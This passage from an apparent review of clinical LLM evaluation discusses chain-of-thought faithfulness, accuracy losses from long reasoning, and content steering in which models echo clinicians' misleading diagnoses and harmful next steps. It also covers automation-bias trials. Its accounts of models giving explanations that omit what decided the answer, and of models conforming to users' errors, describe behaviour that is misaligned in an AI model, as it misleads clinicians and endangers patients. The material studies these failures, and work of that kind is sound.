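The hint test is therefore the better evidence, though it supports the narrower claim that an explanation can leave out what decided the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical evaluation. It found no clinical study that compares a model's stated reasoning with its internal computation.

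### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

A long chain of reasoning may lower accuracy on clinical records, even though it looks like careful work. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included extracting drug names, assigning codes and classifying diagnoses. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to reason step by step first. When told to reason first, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) had lower average scores. Strong models lost little, with DeepSeek R1 falling from 44.2 to 42.1 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7, while weaker ones generally lost more.

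Wu and colleagues blame the losses on errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning and on chains that drift away from the record. GPT-4o lost about 5% on the cases where it wrote least and about 15% where it wrote most. Losses were smaller when the chain kept to the conditions and treatments named in the record. Chains that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. A clinician who reviewed some of the chains also found old illnesses treated as current ones, which a doctor can catch by checking the dates.

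The study compares two prompts, not reasoning models with other models. DeepSeek R1 reasons with either prompt, so its lower score reflects a request for extra steps on top of its usual ones. The study's full results suggest that built-in reasoning helps. With the answer-only prompt, the small Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with its thinking mode on and 33.9 with it off, and larger Qwen3 models also gained, though by less. On this evidence, doctors have little reason to avoid reasoning models or to add "think step by step" when asking a model to pull a drug list out of a chart.

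More reasoning can also reduce accuracy when the model already has the passage it needs. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula repeatedly prompted their models to reflect further until they had written a minimum amount. Without the abstract, this generally helped, and the medical model MedGemma 27B rose from 43.3% with a direct answer to 50.0% with the longest reasoning. With the abstract, its accuracy peaked at 77.4% after ordinary step-by-step reasoning and fell to 70.1% at the longest setting. Across the five models, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points from the best setting to the longest, as further reflection led the models to abandon correct answers they had taken from the text. These are small models, and a larger one may be less likely to abandon a correct answer. Still, a doctor who has pasted in the relevant guideline shouldn't assume that the highest effort setting is the safest.

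Moëll and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek R1, which answered 93 of 100 exam questions correctly. Its reasoning averaged 3,648 characters for correct answers and 8,118 for wrong ones. They suggest treating reasoning under 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable. Seven errors are weak evidence for that threshold, especially since hard questions need more reasoning and also produce more mistakes. The reasoning behind wrong answers also varied widely in length, so short reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer.

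Some of the extra length is repetition. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) studied a model for maternal and child health that had to stop reasoning after 3,000 tokens. In 94 of 434 cases it had not produced a usable answer by then, but in 75 of those 94 the text already stated a diagnosis. When the researchers made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75, so it had usually reached an answer and kept writing. Only 41 of the 75 diagnoses were right.

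### What a visible chain can catch

An incomplete explanation of how a model reached its answer can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They used language models as observers, showed them a model's answer about one patient, and asked them to predict its answer about another who differed in one or two respects. The observers made one prediction without the model's explanation and one with it. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer.

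The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. The 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11% and 37%, and the result held when observers read chains of thought instead of finished explanations. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that the explanation carries some information from inside the model. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer, and the figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%.

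The more practical benefit for a clinician is that the displayed reasoning shows the premises behind an answer. One question that DeepSeek R1 got wrong was about a 48-year-old woman with porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease in which sunlight blisters the skin. Moëll and colleagues report that the model correctly identified the disease and its two main treatments, drawing blood to remove iron and a low dose of hydroxychloroquine. It chose the drug because the patient's ferritin, a measure of stored iron, was normal. The ferritin value was correct, but drawing blood can work even when iron is normal, and it is usually the first choice. A doctor who saw only "start hydroxychloroquine" might find it reasonable, but one who also saw the reasoning could look up whether normal ferritin is grounds for choosing the drug.

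Checking only the facts would have missed this error, because the mistake was in the rule that connected them to the treatment. Even Sim and Chen's illustration of deduction contains such a mistake. They infer that a patient has no brain aneurysm because a CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling, but an aneurysm that hasn't burst need not cause either, so the scan does not rule one out.

A chain is also useful when it disagrees with the answer. In another of the seven errors, a three-week-old baby was vomiting green bile, a sign of a blocked gut. DeepSeek R1 reached the correct diagnosis in its chain, an abnormally placed pancreas that was squeezing the gut, but then answered that the gut had never opened. A doctor who sees only the answer may prepare for the wrong condition. Reading the chain as well reveals the contradiction and sends the doctor back to the record, where the baby's age settles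 the question, because a complete blockage would have shown itself well before three weeks. Moëll and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch once in 100 questions, and argue that clinicians should have both the chain and the answer.

Suppose that the record of the woman on the stairs includes a line from last year, "breathless again, likely anxiety". The model suggests a panic attack, explaining that she has no fever, that her chest sounds clear and that she has been worried about her recovery. The doctor is reassured after checking that all three statements are true. But the model gave that answer because of the old note, which the explanation doesn't mention. This case is invented, but it has the same structure as the hint experiments, and reading the explanation more carefully would not help. The doctor would do better to look for what the explanation fails to account for, such as the sore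 calf and the low oxygen. The doctor can also run a version of the hint test on this patient by deleting the old note and asking again a few times.

A randomised trial provides some evidence that explanations can improve doctors' decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the radiologists without AI and 7.2 above those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

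Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning steps helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with steps and 25% to 31% of the time when it came without them. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The quality of the reasoning also seemed to matter little. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the steps were sound and 94% if they were faulty. Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out steps and 75% when it did not. The benefit remained after adjusting for this difference, but not in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The steps may have made correct advice more persuasive without helping radiologists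 detect errors.

### What can be verified

A doctor can check statements in the displayed reasoning about the patient or about medicine, but mostly cannot check statements about the model.

| On the screen | Where to check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient, such as a normal ferritin | The patient's record, including the date | Whether it affected the answer |
| A medical rule, such as when to draw blood for porphyria | A guideline or textbook | Whether the model applied it or added it afterwards |
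| A citation | The cited paper | Whether the answer depends on it |
| The diagnosis reached in the chain | The final answer | Which is right, if they differ |
| A summary of the chain | The record, for the facts it contains | What it left out |
| "Because" | Nowhere directly; asking again without the finding gives a clue | What produced the answer |
| Stated confidence | Nowhere, for a single patient | How often answers with that score are right |

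A doctor can work through the first three rows and still miss the clot, because checking the record confirms only what the model mentioned. The doctor will notice that the explanation doesn't account for the sore calf only if they already know about it from the patient or the notes.

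## Which should give an opinion first, the clinician or the model

The doctor treating the woman on the stairs can consult a model before or after forming an opinion. If the model goes first, the conditions it lists may determine which ones the doctor considers. If the doctor goes first and types "probably bronchitis" along with the woman's symptoms, that guess may determine what the model lists. Either way, the two opinions may agree more than they should.

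### What doctors gained from a model

Four randomised trials measured how much doctors gain from a model's advice on written cases, and two of them fixed the order.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work on up to six diagnostic cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, an older model that does not reason before answering. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. The same group tested management decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), in which 92 doctors worked through five cases, receiving the facts in stages. In both trials, doctors with GPT-4 could consult it at any point.

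Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases but controlled whether the doctor or the model answered first. They prompted GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and then compare its diagnoses with the doctor's. One group of 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 doctors answered first, pasted in their answers with the case, and could then revise them.

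Only one of the four trials used a reasoning model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France, to diagnose up to ten difficult kidney cases. One group had no AI, while the other named up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change its answers.

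| Trial | Model | Who went first | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctors chose | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | GPT-4 | Doctors chose | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 | Model | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctor | 75% | 82% | 87% |
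| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Doctor | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the 2024 trial, the tool far outscored the doctors, but using it barely improved their scores. The true effect could be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that a modest benefit is still possible. The review adds that the trial did not test any of the explanations its authors proposed, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions.

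In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. The marking may also have inflated their scores, because wrong statements lost no marks and longer answers tended to score higher. Their lead of 6.5 points fell to 3.7 after an adjustment for length. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), suggests that the two trials may differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. Neither trial can separate the effects of these factors.

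The trial by Everett and colleagues compares the two orders directly, but the result is unclear. The model-first group scored 3 points higher overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, that group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16. But the groups differed in more than order. A table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with the model's was meant to appear automatically in the doctor-first group and only on request in the model-first group, and it failed to appear in 10% of the doctor-first cases.

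The 75% baseline comes from the doctor-first group's own answers before they saw the model's, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they did better after reading the model's analysis in 52 cases and worse in 12.

In the kidney trial, GPT-5's suggestion was fixed, so a doctor's first answer could not influence it. Doctors corrected themselves in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the answers that were correct at the start, and GPT-5 was probably right in most of those cases too, so this is weak evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice.

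Before seeing any suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The gap may be due to chance, but doctors who know help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer. That would weaken the main argument for having them answer first.

### How the doctor's opinion ends up in the model's

Everett and colleagues read a sample of 58 transcripts and found that the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. This happened even though the prompt had told the model to do its own analysis in both groups.

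Several of the same researchers then studied this effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026). They used 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models, most at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant analysed each case first without any suggestions, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then with a misleading version of that list. The researchers ran every combination 20 times because a model's answers vary between runs.

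One patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body cannot absorb vitamin B12. The expert's list included this diagnosis along with infections, blood cancers and autoimmune diseases, and its next steps were a B12 test and a bone marrow biopsy. The misleading list left out only pernicious anaemia, and its next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest, such as starting high-dose steroids or sending the patient home with iron tablets. With both lists, the prompt included an instruction not to mimic the clinician.

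When given the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. When given the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. The table gives the share of runs in which six of the variants listed the correct diagnosis.

| Variant | Case alone | With expert's list | With misleading list |
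|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The gain of 20.4 points overstates how much the expert improved the models' reasoning. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list would succeed every time without reasoning about the patient's case. GPT-4o seems to have copied a good deal. When its list differed only in lacking the correct diagnosis, it did much worse than with no list at all.

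Lopez and colleagues concede that their design cannot separate copying from better reasoning. There is some sign of better reasoning, because every variant also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after seeing the expert's list. Copying alone does not explain this as easily, since the model still had to choose among the items, but choosing is easier from a short list known to contain the answer.

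The average loss of 5.4 points is also misleading, because about half of it comes from three models that answer without reasoning (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the non-thinking version of Qwen3). The other 18 variants lost about 3 points on average. But the loss may be larger for real patients, because their cases are always new to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking lost nothing on cases published before its training data ended, which it may have seen in training, but it lost 7.5 points on later ones. Most of the Claude and Gemini variants show a similar difference, although GPT-5 with reasoning does not.

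Lopez and colleagues measured content steering, in which a model repeats a clinician's ideas as its own, by comparing each model's overlap with the expert before and after it saw the expert's list. They needed a baseline because a good doctor and a good model will agree on many things anyway. Without any input, the models' lists shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs, and this rose to 93.5% after the models saw the expert's list. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

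When a doctor's own idea steers a model's answer, the doctor can easily mistake the result for independent agreement. Flattery is fairly easy to spot because the answer praises the doctor's idea, but a steered answer presents the idea under a heading such as "independent analysis", with reasons and no sign that it came from the doctor. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may check an output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspect.

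A model's agreement with a clinician is evidence only if the model would have disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, and sometimes it would not have. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the notes that doctors had written in the earlier trial. On one of the six cases, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs when it worked alone, but in only 2.2% after reading the notes of nine doctors who had missed it. It would therefore rarely have corrected the doctors who most needed a second opinion. On three other cases, GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis every time after reading notes from doctors who had missed it.

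### Whether more reasoning helps

Some models were more resistant to the misleading list at higher reasoning effort. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the low, medium and high settings. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points in its ordinary version and 3.9 in its thinking version. Effort may not explain all of this, because in both families the versions with and without reasoning are separate models. Effort does seem to help within GPT-5's reasoning model, where the loss fell from about 5.5 points at the minimal setting to 1.7 at the high one.

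More thinking had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It lost 3.2 points without thinking, 4.9 with the smallest thinking budget, 1.6 with a budget of 16,000 tokens and 2.9 with 32,000. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either of its settings, so more thinking could improve little. A hospital can't assume that more thinking will protect its doctors from their own mistakes, so it has to test the particular model it uses.

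More reasoning can also make a model less likely to change its diagnosis, even when the diagnosis is wrong. In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model commit to a final diagnosis, which a simulated clinician then disputed. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis almost every time in both situations. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86.4% of the arguments for a correct diagnosis and rejected 54.3% of those for a wrong one. With more reasoning, it rejected up to 93.8% of the arguments for a wrong diagnosis but accepted only about 26% of those for a correct one.

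So the setting that makes GPT-5 less likely to adopt a doctor's mistake also makes it less likely to accept a doctor's correction. This problem is limited, because the doctor makes the decision and can ignore the model. But if a reasoning model keeps its answer when a doctor disagrees, the doctor should not treat that as strong evidence that the answer is right.

The models also responded differently when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons (45.7%) than when the clinician only named the wrong diagnosis (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare statement as the verdict of an authority and examine an argument more critically, but they did not test this.

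### Running the same case twenty times

The next steps a misleading list recommends can do more harm than its diagnoses. Clinicians rated how badly each misleading recommendation might hurt the patient, from mild harm to death, and the researchers counted how many of these recommendations the models repeated. The models did not repeat them in every run, so the researchers could try a filter that keeps a recommendation only if it appears in more than half of the 20 runs.

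If the model recommends a B12 test for the patient with pernicious anaemia in 16 runs and sending the patient home with iron tablets in 7, the filter keeps the test and drops the tablets. Across all 21 variants, the share of potentially fatal recommendations that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share for severe harm fell from 41.0% to 9.7%. Ten variants had no potentially fatal recommendations left. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still had about 30% of theirs, because they repeated those recommendations in most runs.

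The fall from 32.1% to 5.3% looks more impressive than it is. The first figure counts every recommendation that appeared in at least one of the 20 runs, but a doctor normally runs a case once. Suppose there are ten dangerous recommendations, and the model repeats one of them in 18 of 20 runs, three of them in 2 runs each, and the other six never. By the study's method, the model repeats 40% of them before the filter and 10% after it. A doctor who runs the case once would see an average of 12% of them:

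(1 × 18/20 + 3 × 2/20) ÷ 10 = 0.12

For this doctor, the filter reduces the risk from 12% to 10%, but it also makes the recommendation that used to appear in 90% of runs appear every time. The real benefit depends on how often the models repeat each recommendation, and it is probably well below the 83.5% reduction reported in the study for potentially fatal recommendations. The published percentages imply that there were only 27 recommendations in that group.

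The filter also removes some good advice. When the researchers applied it to the expert's 214 helpful next steps, it kept an average of 73.1% and removed 20.5%. The models had never repeated the remaining 6.4%. Gemini's variants, which copied the least from a misleading list, kept only 51% to 55% of the helpful steps. GPT-4o kept 95.8%, but it had also copied the largest number of harmful steps.

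These figures cover only advice that the doctor had already typed in. The study did not measure how many good ideas from the models the filter would remove, although new ideas are the main reason to ask for a second opinion. If a model suggests a rare but correct test in six of 20 runs, the filter will discard it. Twenty runs also cost about twenty times as much as one. A majority vote removes only errors that appear in a minority of runs, so the consistent errors that Kim and colleagues found would pass through.

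### Telling the model that one might be wrong

A much easier precaution is for clinicians to admit their doubts. Lopez and colleagues put a short statement before the clinician's list, saying that the clinician was not confident and might have made errors. They tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking and Gemini 3 Flash at low effort.

With the statement, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash no longer lost accuracy after a misleading list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, slightly more than its 70.5% alone. The expert's list still helped all three models as much as before. Doctors therefore don't need to know whether their reasoning is sound before adding the statement, because it doesn't seem to make good reasoning less helpful to the model.

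The statement also asked the model to do an unbiased analysis and not let the clinician's reasoning affect it, so the admission of doubt may not be the only cause of the improvement. However, the standard prompt already asked for an independent analysis, and that had not been enough. A separate change, which described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes, improved accuracy about as much.

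Neither change reliably stopped the most dangerous recommendations. Across the three models, the changes cut the share of moderately harmful recommendations that appeared in most runs from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share of potentially fatal recommendations that appeared in at least one run fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal recommendations with the original prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the changes. A doctor considering a risky step should leave it out of the prompt and see whether the model proposes it.

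### Choosing an order

Letting the model go first keeps its opinion independent, but may influence the doctor's. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports on a study of skin disease in which people deferred more to an AI system if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest that users state a hypothesis first. The next section covers trials of automation bias, which tested how doctors respond to wrong advice.

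The model-first group did better in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but this does not establish that the model should give its opinion first. GPT-4 averaged 87% on those cases, so a doctor who simply copied it would have scored about as well as the group, which achieved 85%. Deferring to advice that is nearly always good raises the average score and rarely exposes the danger of following bad advice. The transcripts are some evidence that doctors in this group did not simply copy the model, since its list rarely included all three of a doctor's diagnoses, but the trial gave them few chances to be misled.

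If the doctor gives an opinion first, the model can't influence it, but the doctor's opinion can influence the model's once it is typed in. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's opinion first if the model tends to conform. They suggest using a reasoning model that is less likely to change its answer for a separate second opinion rather than for discussion.

A doctor can form an opinion first without sharing it with the model. The woman's doctor could write down "bronchitis, perhaps pneumonia", give the model only her symptoms, history and test results, and then compare the two lists. This keeps the opinions independent until the comparison. The kidney trial worked roughly this way, and its doctors improved a great deal but still ignored about half of the corrections they needed. The doctor, rather than the model, should also make the comparison. Lopez and colleagues warn that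 steering can return whenever a model combines its own reasoning with a clinician's, even if the two were carefully kept apart until then.

It is hard for a doctor to describe a case without conveying an opinion. A doctor who suspects bronchitis may describe the cough in detail and forget to mention the calf, so the choice of facts can suggest the diagnosis. The problem is bigger for a tool that reads the patient's chart. It always gives its opinion second, because the chart already contains what earlier doctors thought, including last year's note that the woman's breathlessness was "likely anxiety".

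## When clinicians accept wrong advice, and what training and design can do

The doctor's opinion and the model's will sometimes differ, even when the doctor carefully keeps them separate, and the doctor then has to choose between them. Suppose the doctor treating the woman on the stairs has written down "blood clot?" and the model suggests a panic attack. Automation bias makes the doctor too ready to abandon the suspicion of a clot. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support.

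### Why wrong advice gets through

Most advice from a good tool is right, so checking it feels like a waste of time. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check each suggestion. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the doctor spends an average of 40 minutes on checks for every error found. If it is right 99% of the time, the average rises to 200 minutes. A busy doctor who stops checking is responding sensibly to these odds, but will miss most of the remaining errors.

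*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often, so the experiment is better evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists than of how much it would do so in a clinic.

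Language models may make the problem worse because they write so well. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, calls this the "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues is some evidence against the simplest version of the idea, since wrong diagnoses misled radiologists most when presented as a ranked list, which has hardly any prose.

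*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that doctors also defer more when advice is hard to check, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than specialists do. This is a problem because clinicians often consult these tools about fields other than their own. The review also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals made less accurate diagnoses with wrong advice than with no advice.

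Time pressure and fatigue probably contribute too. A doctor at the end of a long shift has less attention to spare and may feel that the tool shares the responsibility. Some doctors may also worry about having to justify overruling a machine (a later section discusses mock-jury studies of this). The error may even start with the doctor, since content steering can make a doctor's own guess look like the model's analysis. These explanations are reasonable, but the trials below did not vary time pressure or fatigue to measure their effects.

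### Trained doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

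Half the doctors received the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Opening the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Other doctors then graded the answers without knowing which group had written them.

The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group named the correct diagnosis as the most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

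The average of 14 points covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors lost nothing on the three sound cases, they must have lost about 28 points on each flawed one:

(3 × 28 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 14

The true figure could be lower or higher. A doctor who catches one error may distrust the next recommendation even though it is sound, and some of the 14 points would then come from cases with sound recommendations. But if the doctors who never opened the recommendations lost nothing, the average loss among those who did would be closer to 40 points than 28.

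Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect the doctors in this trial. The training may have reduced the harm from flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it and others not to, then give both groups flawed advice.

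An earlier trial by the same team also did not test the effect of training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors in Pakistan worked through up to six vignettes. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. An announcement for a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, attributes this gain to the training, but both groups were trained and differed only in access to the model.

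Indirect evidence suggests that training helps. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not train its participants, doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it. But the American doctors in that trial started from 74%, so they had much less room to improve than the Pakistani doctors, who started from 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained Pakistani doctors who used it, so even they left many of its correct suggestions unused.

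Both trials in Pakistan gave doctors more time than many have at work. Participants had 75 minutes for six vignettes, or 12.5 minutes each, with no patient to talk to or examine. In one trial at the Kenyan clinics described below, the median consultation took 11 minutes. Doctors with that little time may accept wrong advice more often than participants in the Pakistani trials did.

### How often a model can be wrong before it does harm

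The trial with planted errors compared good advice with bad and had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 73.3% score may be better than the doctors would have achieved on their own. Whether a fallible model helps overall depends on how much doctors improve with correct advice, how much worse they do with wrong advice, and how often the model is wrong.

Let *G* be the number of points a doctor gains over working alone when the advice is right. Let *D* be the drop from right advice to wrong advice, and *e* the share of cases in which the model is wrong. The doctor gains *G* in the cases with right advice and *G* − *D* in the others, so the average gain is:

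(1 − *e*) × *G* + *e* × (*G* − *D*) = *G* − *e* × *D*

This reaches zero when *e* = *G* ÷ *D*. The table uses the estimated drop of 28 points for *D* and takes *G* from three trials. It is only an illustration, because it combines different doctors, cases and models.

| Doctors | Gain with the model | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 27.5 points | 98% |
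| Everett and colleagues, model first | 10 points | 36% |
| Goh and colleagues | 2 points | 7% |

The first row is surprising, but these doctors scored so low on their own that wrong advice would take them back to roughly where they started. A doctor who already gets most cases right can lose more accuracy from wrong advice and gain less from correct advice. The same tool could therefore help an inexperienced doctor in a remote clinic and slightly reduce a specialist's accuracy.

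The model was sometimes wrong in all of these trials, so the measured gains already reflect its errors, and the real break-even rates are somewhat higher than those in the table. Error rates have still been this high in some cases. OpenAI's o1 missed the diagnosis in about a third of emergency patients at triage. At that rate, a doctor who gains 10 points from right advice would end up less than one point ahead.

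Marks on a test are also a poor measure of harm. Take the same doctor, who gains 10 points over working alone when the advice is right and loses 18 when it is wrong. If each point lost hurts patients five times as much as each point gained helps them, the break-even error rate falls from 36% to 10%:

10 ÷ (10 + 5 × 18) = 0.10

The factor of five is arbitrary, but a missed clot can kill, while better advice often only speeds up a diagnosis the doctor would have reached anyway.

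The drop also may not stay at 28 points as models improve. In the trial, half of the recommendations given to the altered group were wrong, so its doctors had several chances to become suspicious. If a model errs only once in 50 cases, a doctor may have stopped checking long before it makes an error. Better models would then cause fewer bad decisions in total, but doctors would catch a smaller share of the errors.

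### A warning light next to the advice

If doctors cannot check everything, a tool could show them where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a colour.

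The rating is the average of the confidence scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each generate for the recommendation, according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests, orange if it is at or above that level but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and it recommends treating the woman on the stairs for a panic attack. Two of the models take her sore calf into account and rate the recommendation 40% and 65%, while the third rates it 90%. The average is 65%, so the light is red, and the doctor has good reason to look again. If all three fail to account for the calf and rate the recommendation 95%, 92% and 95%, the average is 94% and the light is orange, as it would be for a correct recommendation with an average of 98%.

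The group with the notice and the rating scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on each rose by about 15 points, roughly half of the 28 points by which errors appear to have lowered scores in the first trial. The range includes both almost no recovery and almost complete recovery of those points. The comparison is also rough because the second trial used a newer version of ChatGPT.

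The score depended heavily on the top diagnosis. The most accurate one earned 18 points and a reasonable one 9, while each plausible alternative, correct finding or correct next step earned at most 1 (registry details reproduced in Syfrah, 2026). A doctor who adopted a planted wrong diagnosis could therefore lose most of the marks for a case, even if the rest of their reasoning was good. The trial introduced the notice and the rating together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

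The rating probably works better on planted errors than it would on real ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's text, so the three models were judging mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would rate its own advice, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to approve that diagnosis. The other two models come from different companies, but they can share its blind spots, as the models that Ismail and colleagues tested did.

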